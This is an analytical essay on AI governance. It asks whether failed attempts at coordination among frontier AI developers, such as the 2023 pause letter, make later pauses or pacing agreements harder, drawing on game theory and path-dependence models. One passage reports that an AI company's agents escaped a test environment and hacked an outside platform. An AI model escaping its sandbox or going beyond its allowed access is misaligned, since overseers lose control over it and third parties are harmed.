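# Does failed coordination among AI developers make later coordination harder?

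## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Coordination among AI developers means that several companies or states limit their own conduct on the understanding that the others will do the same. The companies are mostly frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Attempts go back at least to 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. In September 2026, six US companies signed a voluntary White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Most of the early attempts fell short. One argument is that each such failure makes the next attempt harder than it would otherwise have been.

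Suppose four frontier developers try to agree on a three-month delay before any of them lets its models take over the design of their successors, and the talks collapse. Two years later, somebody proposes the delay again. By now each company remembers who walked out, has published its reasons for thinking that delays don't work, and has borrowed heavily for data centres that earn nothing while idle. According to the argument, this second negotiation is harder than it would have been on the same day if the earlier talks had never happened. Nobody can observe that alternative negotiation, so the two can't be compared directly.

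"Failed" can also mean several things. The parties may never adopt a proposal, they may adopt an agreement and then break it, or they may keep it to the letter while continuing the conduct it was meant to change. There is no reason to expect the same after-effects from all of these. An outsider learns a good deal about whether companies keep their word when one of them breaks an agreement, but little when none of them adopts a proposal.

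### What developers would agree on, and why none wants to go first

A pause stops some AI development for a time, while pacing slows it without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports pacing but opposes a pause. Under the pacing he describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), companies continue training but take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

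Developers could also agree on common safety standards, or on admitting outside evaluators. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems, would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee and report on whether the company keeps its commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. The evaluators would also support conditional commitments (promises to limit one's conduct if named others verifiably do the same), which are worth very little when nobody can verify compliance.

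Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but slowing down alone is harder. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why. In a race where coming first pays more than coming second, a company that cuts its safety testing to move faster raises its expected rank and lowers everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut testing too. If they all do, they end up in about the same order as before, but with riskier systems. The argument requires at least a moderate advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers do better in many markets. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed too, don't race to the bottom in the same way. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe products expensive for the firms that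 sell them.

In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting *whatever the others do*. Askell and colleagues relax this in their definition, so that each does better by defecting *given what it expects the others to do*. Under the textbook version, in a single round, a bad precedent is harmless because the company would have defected anyway. Under the relaxed version, a company might hold back if it expected the others to, so anything that damages that expectation can lead it to defect. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from July 2026, describes a situation in which everyone may be safer slowing together and any lab that slows alone risks defeat. It uses the textbook name, but the situation fits either version.

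People at AI developers talk mostly about the danger of slowing down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Anthropic had already dropped a commitment to pause when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in February 2026. Under the earlier policy, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic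 ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

### How a failure could do damage

The argument relies on three mechanisms. The simplest is precedent, where people use past outcomes to predict what others will do. A developer whose rivals abandoned last year's talks expects them to abandon this year's, and keeps to its training schedule. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation: high trust, large shared gains, little to lose if others don't reciprocate, little to gain from cheating, and large shared losses if everybody cheats. A failed attempt most directly affects trust, and how far it should lower trust depends on how people update their beliefs. The other four conditions depend mainly on the technology and the market.

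Rationalisation means adopting reasons for an outcome or choice because it has happened or is convenient, rather than because of new evidence. For example, a company might drop a promise to pause and then come to believe that pauses never helped safety. Outsiders find rationalisation hard to recognise because a convenient reason can also be a good one. Kaplan's remark is a rationalisation if Anthropic's worry about competitors came after the decision, but an ordinary business judgment if the competitors' conduct changed the company's mind. Amodei now writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He may well be right. The wording of such a reason doesn't show whether it is a rationalisation. More useful evidence is when the reason first appeared and whether its holder would give it up if the facts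 changed.

Another possible mechanism is entrenchment, the growth of investments, organisations and rules that make the existing arrangement hard to change. For example, lenders who financed a data centre after one proposed slowdown failed stand to lose money if a later slowdown succeeds. Axios put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%, and the share of US wealth invested in those equities at a record one third. Political scientists often explain entrenchment by increasing returns, meaning that the more often people make a choice, the more they benefit from making it again. Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that such processes are common in politics. But Page showed in *Path Dependence* (2006) that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter. Investment in AI might also have grown at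 the same rate if nobody had ever proposed a slowdown, in which case the failed proposal did not cause the entrenchment.

### Harder than what?

People who say that failure makes coordination harder may mean any of three things, and they often slide between them.

People who say that failed coordination makes later coordination harder may mean only that coordination gets harder with time. This is a background trend, a change that makes agreement harder or easier whether or not anyone has tried and failed. The standard example is a growing number of developers, since ten companies are harder to bring together than three.

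The claim may mean that coordination is harder after a failed attempt than it would have been if nobody had tried. This is path dependence, in which earlier events change which outcomes are likely later, even when present conditions are otherwise the same. Only this version of the claim would give a reason not to attempt an agreement that is likely to fail.

The claim may also mean that coordination is harder after a failure than it would have been after a success. This version is easier to satisfy, because it can be true even if failure has no effect, as long as success helps. Adopting a policy changes the politics that later sustain or undo it, an effect known as policy feedback. For example, an inspectorate hires staff and companies build compliance departments, and both then have reasons to keep the rules. A failed attempt forgoes this support without necessarily doing any harm.

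A hypothetical example separates the effect of a failed attempt from other reasons later coordination might be harder. Suppose an attempt this year has a 30% chance of success. An attempt next year will have a 20% chance if nobody tries this year, 20% if somebody tries and fails, and 50% if somebody tries and succeeds. Coordination gets harder over time, and the chance is lower after a failure than after a success, but the failure itself does no damage because the chance would also be 20% without an attempt. If the chance after a failure were 10% instead, it would be 20 points lower than this year's, with half the fall due to the trend and half to the failure. An outside observer would see the total fall but not how much of it the failure caused.

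The claim also leaves open how long the damage lasts. Page distinguishes processes in which history affects the next outcome from those in which it affects the long-run pattern. His example is the settlement of the American West. Which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where others had moved in the previous three years, but people would eventually have gone from Ohio to California with or without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill. A failed AI agreement might likewise delay the next one by two years without changing the eventual outcome, though how much the delay matters would depend on what developers build in the meantime.

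### Selection

People who were unemployed in the past are more likely than others to be unemployed now. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) distinguished two explanations for patterns of this kind. One is true state dependence, in which being out of work itself damages a person's prospects, for instance through lost experience. The other is spurious state dependence, in which some people were harder to employ all along, for reasons the statistician has not measured, and their past unemployment is only a sign of this. The difference matters for policy because a temporary cut in unemployment has lasting benefits if the state dependence is true, as the economist Edmund Phelps had assumed, but not if it is spurious, as Cripps and Tarling had assumed.

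Heckman illustrates the problem with urns. Each person draws a ball from their own urn, puts it back, and experiences the event if the ball is red. In one version, the urns contain different proportions of red balls from the start, and drawing doesn't change them. Someone who has often drawn red probably has a lot of red balls and will draw red again. In another version, the urns start out identical and every red draw adds more red balls. In both versions, past reds predict future reds. Heckman also describes a version in which a random handful of balls is replaced after each draw, regardless of the colour drawn. Past draws still predict future ones, but less and less as time passes.

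In the urn comparison, a red ball represents a failed negotiation. Attempts fail most often where coordination was already hard, so we would expect a run of failures even if no failure caused another. This selection problem makes the urn with random swaps probably the best model of AI politics, because relations between Washington and Beijing change for reasons unrelated to the negotiations, and two attempts made close together face similar conditions.

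*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) gives a prominent explanation for the failure of international efforts that does not rely on path dependence. It attributes the failure to the present political economy of AI. It argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give third parties access to confidential model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. If so, the next summit would face both obstacles even if no earlier summit had been disappointing.

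The bias has a known direction. For his own subject, the employment of married women, Heckman writes:

d(i,t) = φ(i) + δ · Σ d(i,t′) + U(i,t), summing over all earlier periods t′ < t

Here d(i,t) is 1 if woman i works in period t and 0 if she doesn't, φ(i) is her own standing tendency to work, U(i,t) is chance, and δ is the effect of each earlier period of work. If an analyst gives every woman the same φ, the differences between women end up in the error term. Those differences are correlated with past work, so the estimate of δ is too large. In Heckman's data, past work still had an effect for women beyond their childbearing years after proper allowance for these differences, but the cruder methods "dramatically overstate" it. Someone who reads the AI record casually makes the same mistake and so tends to favour the claim.

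The remedy is to follow many individuals over time and let each have its own φ, but for AI we have only one world and a handful of attempts to study. People also choose when to try, often just after something has alarmed them, so the quiet years that might serve as the "no attempt" comparison differ in other ways. Later proposals also rarely repeat earlier ones. If a modest limit on the pace of development succeeds after a pause failed, that may be only because the proposers asked for less.

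### Ways a failure could help

A fair test has to allow for the possibility that failed coordination makes later coordination easier. Negotiators learn which clause the other side could not accept, and rewrite it. Companies also gain experience. According to Amodei's second essay, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Whatever those evaluators learn about checking a developer's promises will be available for a later agreement even if the current effort fails.

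Failed attempts at coordination can leave institutions in place. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from case studies in finance, cybersecurity and public health that governance after a crisis works best when it can draw on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends standing venues and shared protocols for AI on similar grounds. Attempts also organise supporters. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Even if the government did nothing, the signatories would still know how many colleagues share their worry.

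Shocks complicate the evidence because they can change minds independently of earlier attempts at coordination. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. If coordination becomes easier after such an event, earlier failures may still have left it harder than it would otherwise have been.

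### What each kind of evidence can bear

Formal models can show whether the claim is logically consistent and under which assumptions a failure lowers the odds of later success, but not whether AI companies meet those assumptions.

Laboratory experiments deal with selection best, because an experimenter can decide at random which groups fail. If the experimenter only observes groups that fail on their own, the selection problem remains. Experiments are less realistic, though, because volunteers playing for small sums have no shareholders or lobbyists. The results are therefore far more relevant to precedent than to entrenchment. Other experiments can test whether people invent reasons after the fact. Company documents show what reasons a company gave, in what words and when, but they don't establish its motives.

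The history of domestic regulation and treaties involves real stakes and includes many separate cases with repeated attempts in each, which is roughly the kind of data Heckman asks for. But the failures weren't randomly assigned, and a legislature that rejects a bill twice may have disliked it both times, without the first rejection affecting the second. Figures on investment and lobbying measure how entrenched the present arrangement is, but not whether any failed attempt helped entrench it.

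The record of AI developers is the only direct evidence, but it covers less than four years, during which the technology, the money and the politics all changed at once. It can refute the most extreme version of the claim, that one failure makes later coordination impossible. It is much too short to show whether a modest decline in coordination was caused by an earlier failure or by other trends.

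## Arguments for early attempts and for waiting

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. People who worry about AI have argued ever since about whether it was wise to ask so early.

Even the signatories were lukewarm about a six-month pause. Later that year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought the technology dangerous. According to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), the organisers could not find one participant to defend the six-month proposal. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case every company could have complied without changing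 what it did.

### Saving the pause for later

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, didn't sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and explained why in 2024 to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. He was more sympathetic to a statement published two months after the letter, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and which the heads of several leading developers signed. His main reason for not signing the letter is that he thinks extra time for safety work will matter more later. He expects progress to speed up enormously once AI systems can do the work of improving AI, and having six months for safety work at that point, rather than two, could make a huge difference. He argues that an early pause adds months that matter less, and may use up the chance of a later one.

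Shulman thinks pausing too early could cause two different losses. The first is the lead that careful developers hold. If only the companies or countries that fear extinction pause, the least worried ones catch up, and the careful ones have less slack when they most need it. The second is political capital. Shulman agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that for any given level of public support, worried people should ask for whatever adds the most safety while annoying everyone else the least. A six-month moratorium annoys a lot of people for an uncertain gain, so Shulman would rather push for alignment research and for governments that can supervise a race between companies. He might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers backed. He also liked the 2023 US executive order, which made companies report on the training of powerful new models, because it left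 a later pause possible.

The point about lead is sound, but it applies to pauses that only some developers join. The point about political capital is weaker. Shulman expects the political momentum to be "much greater" once AI has shown spectacular capabilities. If he is right, most of the will for a later pause will come from what AI is doing at that time, so an attempt in 2023 could not have used it up. Advocates could have lost some of their own reputation and their allies' patience in 2023. Those are real losses, but much smaller than the phrase "only one chance to pause" suggests.

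### Crying wolf

In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that if it were up to him the world would pause AI development at once, but he feared that advocates would ask for a full pause and get a partial one. (He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) For example, a government might ban large training runs for a while without restricting chips or algorithms. The ban could then lapse, perhaps because people feel that its supporters "cried wolf", and companies could quickly make up the lost ground in a fiercer international race than before.

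He thought some incomplete pauses could be good. A US law capping training runs at the then-current level, with broad public support, would in his view probably do good even with weak enforcement and no foreign participation, because of the signal it would send abroad. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He held both views with little confidence. The two cases differ mainly in whether the pause would last, so his worry is more about flimsy agreements than early ones.

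AI developers can gain a reputation for false alarms without attempting a pause. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) responds that these are the people who worried in 2019 about GPT-2, an early language model that "in hindsight seems quaint", and that a pause is convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. The blogger allows that they may be right this time. One blogger's reaction is thin evidence, but it draws on an earlier worry that led OpenAI to delay a release on its own, without an agreement with anyone. The blogger would presumably have discounted the warning even if nobody had ever proposed a pause.

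Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and wants much stronger action on its risks, also thinks the 2023 letter was a mistake and said so at the time. He says the same of several bills that set their computing thresholds too low. But in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he adds that such overreach is "present in absolutely every important cause in history". If so, successful causes overreached too, and an early mistake can't usually be fatal. Advocates can also easily take the precaution of announcing beforehand what a pause is for and what research would count as success, so that six uneventful months would look less like proof that nothing was wrong.

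### Would the time have been any use?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in the 2023 debate that any pause governments were likely to enact would backfire. Alexander reports several of the effects she predicted: developers would move work to countries outside the pause, and the least cautious researchers would follow; companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model; when to lift the pause would become a culture-war issue; and relations between countries inside and outside the pause would worsen.

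She also warned of an overhang. Chips keep improving during a pause in training, so companies can jump ahead all at once when it ends, which leaves less chance to catch problems in intermediate models. How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. The computing power a dollar buys doubled roughly every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it grows about 15% in six months and sixteenfold in ten years. Companies could also stockpile chips, but on these figures the overhang is a serious objection to a ten-year ban on training and a weak one to the 2023 letter.

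Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 because he thought the models were too weak for the time to be well used. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment felt like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

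Not everyone agreed in 2023. Karnofsky wrote then that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, and the handful of alignment researchers whom Alexander asked told him they had as much work as they could handle with GPT-4. Amodei is probably right that researchers can run far more informative experiments now, but time also has uses besides alignment research. Karnofsky expected that it could take years to build security good enough to protect a model's weights from thieves. David Manheim, another participant in the debate, wanted a pause to give governments time to set up a regulator for new models. If Amodei is right overall, little safety work was lost when the letter failed, but that failure could still have made his own proposal harder to carry out three years later.

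### Practice

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2026 against waiting to attempt a pause. She thinks that pausing once would greatly raise the chance of pausing again. In her view, a major obstacle now is the belief that a pause is impossible, which pausing would end. A pause would also leave behind mechanisms for pausing and people who had used them. She thinks something this important should not be tried for the first time when it has to work. She adds that a pause takes time to take effect, so anyone who waits for the last safe moment is likely to miss it. She also argues that much of the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and that seeing institutions change its course might lead people to ask for more.

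One of her readers objected that governments had plenty of practice at restrictions during Covid, but doubted that this had left them better prepared for the next pandemic, because many people had come to resent the measures and opponents had had years to organise. Other readers replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while a pause in AI development would barely affect most people's, and that the rapid vaccine programme was a success to build on. The first reader then qualified the objection, saying that doing something once helps the next time if people agree, during it and afterwards, that it worked, was fair and was worth doing.

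Wilkinson and colleagues give this objection some support, since they treat Covid as the example to avoid. It was large and urgent enough that it should have produced cooperation, but it left few lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats. They attribute this to disputes over the origin of the virus, the politicisation of expertise and the ease of blaming particular countries. A pause in AI development could easily run into all of these problems. If nothing terrible happens during the pause, some people will say it worked and others will say there was never any danger, and neither side will be able to prove its claim.

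Another reader thought that a pause when immediate risk was low could backfire, for instance if China caught up, or if industry groups pointed out, probably correctly, that the pause had done little for safety. This reader gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely rather than less. That is a guess, but nobody in the debate has produced evidence that would move a neutral person far from it.

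### When nobody pauses

Nearly all the discussion so far is about a pause that happened. AI coordination has mostly consisted of other things, such as letters that no company acted on, and the arguments change considerably when we apply them to those cases.

Some of these arguments don't apply to a proposed pause that nobody adopts. A company that never pauses loses no lead to its rivals. No overhang builds up, researchers don't move abroad, and nobody has to argue about when to lift the ban. So most of Belrose's case, and half of Shulman's, gives no reason to think that a failed proposal does harm. Most of the benefit Grace expects is also lost, because a failed proposal creates very little machinery for pausing and gives nobody practice at it.

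Two arguments for waiting still apply when an early attempt fails to bring about a pause. Advocates use up political capital by asking for one, and they can gain a reputation for false alarms. Their credibility may suffer more without a pause than with one. If no disaster follows a pause, they can at least say that the precautions helped. They can't say that if companies ignore the warning and train the bigger model without a disaster.

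Grace's point about belief also applies to failure. If the sense that pausing is impossible is a major obstacle, and a success would remove it, then a public failure ought to reinforce it. Her case for trying early therefore implies a version of the claim that failure makes later coordination harder. How much harder depends on what people expected. Someone who gave the 2023 letter a 5% chance of stopping anyone learned almost nothing when it stopped no one. The collapse of a deal that everybody thought was done would change people's beliefs much more.

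Even a small effect of failure on later coordination could decide whether an early attempt is worth making. Suppose that a late pause would do ten times as much good as an early one, that an early attempt has a 10% chance of success, and that success wouldn't affect the odds of a late pause. If an early pause has a value of 1, the attempt brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If failure lowers the chance of a late pause by f, the expected loss is 0.9 × f × 10 = 9f. The attempt therefore does more harm than good if f is greater than about 0.011, or just over one percentage point. If failure instead adds a point to the chance of a late pause, perhaps because it recruits supporters, the value of the attempt nearly doubles. These numbers are invented, but the effects of failure matter a great deal for any attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

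Alexander suggests a low-stakes approach: governments could start negotiating a treaty and sign only if enough others agreed, so the prediction that China will refuse is no argument against opening talks. That's right if collapsed talks leave everyone where they started, but they don't if failed coordination makes later coordination harder.

### What time does by itself

In 2019, people in AI safety were already asking whether it would become easier or harder over time for the world to agree to delay building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. At the time, DeepMind seemed likely to build it first if anyone did so within a year, but the leader fifteen years out seemed hard to predict. The table lists the factors they considered and marks which are background trends.

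| Change over time | Effect on coordination | Background trend? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing gets cheaper, so more groups can afford to build advanced AI | Harder | Yes |
| More well-funded teams compete, and the leader's margin shrinks | Harder | Yes |
| More researchers and politicians accept that AI could be catastrophic | Easier | Partly, since campaigns can spread the idea or discredit it |
| Developers protect their secrets better, so a company that waits needn't fear theft or staff leaving to build the system elsewhere | Easier | Mostly |
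| Tools for monitoring developers improve faster than ways to evade them | Easier | Partly, since the prospect of an agreement gives people a reason to build them |

In 2019, nobody was sure what the combined effect of these changes would be, or whether security and monitoring were improving. Acceptance could also decline, for instance if a bubble burst and people decided the worry had been hype. But the two changes that make coordination harder are both background trends. If a negotiator has to deal with more companies in 2026 than in 2023, there is no reason to blame the open letter.

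A failed attempt could most plausibly make later coordination harder by making the danger seem less credible (the third row). Yet employees of the frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in large numbers three years after the letter failed. More or fewer of them might have signed without the letter, but it clearly didn't make the subject impossible to raise again.

### After a crisis, or now and badly

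Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the think tank Chatham House in March 2026, would probably consider the argument about early pauses irrelevant. They think rapid progress on global rules may become possible only when a crisis makes the harm from doing nothing too great to ignore. Not every crisis leads to such progress. In their account, the response to the 2008 financial crash succeeded because the harm fell on all the major economies alike, suitable institutions already existed, people understood what had gone wrong, and a few authorities could act fast. The opportunity also passes as attention moves on.

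They therefore want governments to draft treaties now and keep them ready. Their example is a US-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The plan was fully drafted years before countries adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. On this view, a treaty that nobody will sign today can still be used later, and failing to get signatures now does little harm. The 2023 letter contained no treaty text, so it left much less to reuse.

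Three case studies, one of them a failure, can't establish how often a crisis leads to agreement. But if Wilkinson and colleagues are right, earlier failures should matter little once a crisis has overcome resistance. A failure could still matter a lot if it weakened the institutions that would have to act. The World Health Organization entered the pandemic already weakened and without enforcement powers, and could not take charge.

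Mengesha, also writing in March 2026, is less willing to wait, and argues that imperfect mechanisms started sooner "dominate perfect mechanisms implemented later", particularly where institutions have to learn by doing. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. Each plan would state what would make the organization act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. A first version would need only some scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. It could begin in one country or among a few companies.

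The paper's main precedent for starting early is the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report outbreaks. Countries' capacity has lagged behind their promises, and Mengesha concludes that it is best to start building it soon. That is reasonable, but the same regulations were in force when Covid arrived, and the international response was still improvised. Early, imperfect rules evidently don't always become good ones. Mengesha concedes that companies might file plans they can't or won't carry out, and that the registry could create false confidence. The paper also gives a more practical version of the worry about crying wolf, which is that triggers that go off too easily erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards. Still, a registry requires little of developers, and its failure would be much harder to present as proof that they can't cooperate than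 a failed pause would be.

### Conditional pauses

A pause that takes effect only when some condition is met might satisfy both camps. Karnofsky favoured this in 2023, in the form of responsible scaling policies such as Anthropic's original one. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can accept such a rule, because it requires no pause until the danger appears. He thought the most valuable step was getting people to agree that a pause needs preparation, since they could revise the conditions later. He saw a risk that governments would treat the companies' policies as sufficient and do nothing more.

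Such a rule addresses several objections to the 2023 letter. Nobody gives up anything today, the pause comes when there are advanced models to study, and its advocates don't have to claim that current systems are dangerous. *Pacing the Frontier* follows a similar approach. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits it with separating groundwork for a future intervention from a call to intervene now, and with referring to pacing instead of a pause. This approach may reflect a lesson from 2023, though it is also a smaller request.

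It is hard to choose the condition that should trigger a pause. Alexander describes a "surgical" pause, which would begin just before AI became dangerous and last almost as long as less careful rivals would need to catch up with the leader. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for slightly under two years. But we might not know when dangerous AI is close or how big the lead is, and a mistake about either could make the pause useless.

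Karnofsky's kind of pause also differs from a conditional commitment in that it depends on what a company's own models can do, not on what its rivals do. A company that promises only to pause at a certain capability level may have to stop alone, when its models are most valuable and its competitors are close behind. Anthropic dropped a promise of this kind in February 2026, citing its competitors as one reason. Adding a condition about rivals removes that problem but makes verification necessary again.

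Conditional pauses also change the kind of failure to expect. Rather than nobody adopting a proposal, the failure to expect is that a company reaches the threshold at which it promised to pause and carries on. This would happen just when others are deciding whether to rely on such promises.

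## Formal models of coordination after a failure

The Polya urn is a standard mathematical toy model of processes in which one outcome makes the same outcome more likely next time. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black one, so the chance of drawing red next is 2/3. A second red raises it to 3/4. If drawing red stands for a failed attempt at coordination and drawing black for a successful one, each failure makes failure more likely on the next attempt, and each success makes it less likely.

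The share of red balls eventually settles somewhere between almost none and almost all. Pierson stresses how much depends on the early draws. A red ball on the first draw raises the chance of red by 17 percentage points, while one on the hundredth raises it by less than one. Page points out that the order of the draws doesn't affect the chance of red on the next one. Two reds and a black, in any order, leave three red balls and two black ones in the urn. If coordination worked like this, a failure in 2023 would reduce the chance that an attempt in 2027 succeeds by as much as a failure in 2026 would.

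Old failures seem unlikely to count forever, since negotiators change jobs and people forget. Page describes a variant of the urn model in which each added ball is removed after a fixed number of rounds, so old failures stop counting. In another variant, each draw adds a ball of the *opposite* colour. Starting from one ball of each colour, a red draw cuts the chance of red to 1/3, and the urn tends towards half and half whatever the early draws are. Page's political example is a success for one side that spurs the other to mobilise. A failed pause would work the same way if it recruited supporters for the next one. We can't tell from the mathematics which urn model is the right one.

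We may also be unable to tell from a record of outcomes whether failures bred more failures or coordination was hard from the start. Suppose red balls represent failures. A Polya urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same color, so the chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance is also 1/3 for an ordinary urn with a fixed but unknown share of red balls, if every share is equally likely. The two urns give the same probability for every longer sequence too, so somebody who saw only the draws could never tell which urn produced them, which makes this an extreme case of Heckman's selection problem.

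### Lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur replaced the balls with people making choices. He first set out his model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete for users, who arrive one at a time in random order and each make one permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

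Suppose that each new adopter is equally likely to prefer technology A or technology B. Adopters value the one they prefer at 10 and the other at 6, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first everybody follows their own taste, and A's lead rises and falls at random. Once A has five more adopters than B, even people who prefer B choose A, because the five extra adopters outweigh the difference of 4 in taste. From then on everybody chooses A and its lead keeps growing, so the outcome depends on who happened to arrive early. If adoption added nothing to a technology's value, the effect of early arrivals would average out and each technology would end up with about half the users.

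For AI developers, the choice might be between racing and restraint, with each additional racer making restraint less attractive to the rest. But the adopters in Arthur's model know the current payoffs and don't need to guess what later adopters will do, whereas a failed negotiation mainly changes what developers expect each other to do. Arthur discusses such expectations only briefly, for technologies that compete to become a standard. He suggests that expectations about which technology will prevail can be self-fulfilling "even if founded on very little".

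Pierson applies Arthur's argument to politics. He finds all four of Arthur's sources of increasing returns there: high set-up costs, learning by doing, gains from doing what others do, and the wish to back the eventual winner. He argues that politics is especially prone to lock-in because it relies on collective action, is dense with institutions, lets people in authority use their power to gain more, and is so complex that people struggle to learn from mistakes. Reversing course is also hard because competition removes bad arrangements less reliably than in markets, politicians have short time horizons, and political institutions usually favour the status quo.

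Most of this explains why policies last once adopted. A failed agreement leaves no such policy, so whatever happened in its absence gets locked in instead. Short time horizons and a bias towards the status quo also obstruct a first attempt as much as a second, so they aren't evidence that the first attempt's failure made the second harder. Collective action and expectations are the parts of Pierson's list that best fit a failed attempt, because people who think a campaign will fail have little reason to join it.

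### Objections to lock-in

Economists have argued about whether lock-in does any harm. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, but the path it leads to is as good as any other.
- **Second degree:** the path turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
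- **Third degree:** people end up on a worse path although they had, or still have, a feasible way to reach a better one.

Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate three degrees of path dependence with the contest between two video recorder formats, VHS and Beta, which VHS won. The outcome was first-degree path dependence if the formats were equally good, second-degree if Beta later turned out to be better, and third-degree if most buyers preferred Beta from the start but none of them knew that the others did. Liebowitz and Margolis think the third degree is rare, because people who can see an avoidable loss have a reason to prevent it. And if arranging a switch would cost more than it gained, the better path wasn't really available.

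Pierson replies that this may work for products but not for institutions. An inventor can patent a better machine or raise venture capital to build it, but nobody can do either for a better treaty. He is right about that. The version of the story with the uninformed buyers seems a lot like a pause that every company would join if it knew the others would.

Page objects that increasing returns aren't enough to make history matter in the long run, because one option's returns may be much larger than the others'. Petrol, steam and electric cars all had increasing returns a century ago. But petrol was far easier to get to farms than electricity, and most Americans lived in the country, so Page thinks petrol would win nearly every time if we could run history again. Arthur looked at much the same contest and concluded that petrol got a small, temporary lead over steam in the late 1890s that steam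 never made up. Two specialists still disagree about this after a hundred years, so a contest that is still going on will probably be hard to judge too. The money flowing into AI may well attract more money, but that doesn't show that a different outcome in 2023 would have changed much.

Increasing returns aren't necessary for path dependence either. Page imagines an urn with red, maroon, green and brown balls. Each red draw adds a maroon ball and each maroon draw adds a red one, and green and brown are paired in the same way. Drawing any colour makes that colour less likely next time, yet reds and maroons together behave exactly like one colour in a Polya urn. Similarly, a failed treaty might lead to more failed treaties indirectly. For example, it might lead to tighter secrecy, which might then cause the next treaty to fail.

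### Assurance games and prisoner's dilemmas

Unlike these models, game theory includes people who must choose without knowing what the others will do. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each developer would rather pause if the others pause and continue if the others continue. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would rather continue in either case. To tell which of these games describes AI developers, we need to know whether a developer would continue even if it were certain that all the others would pause.

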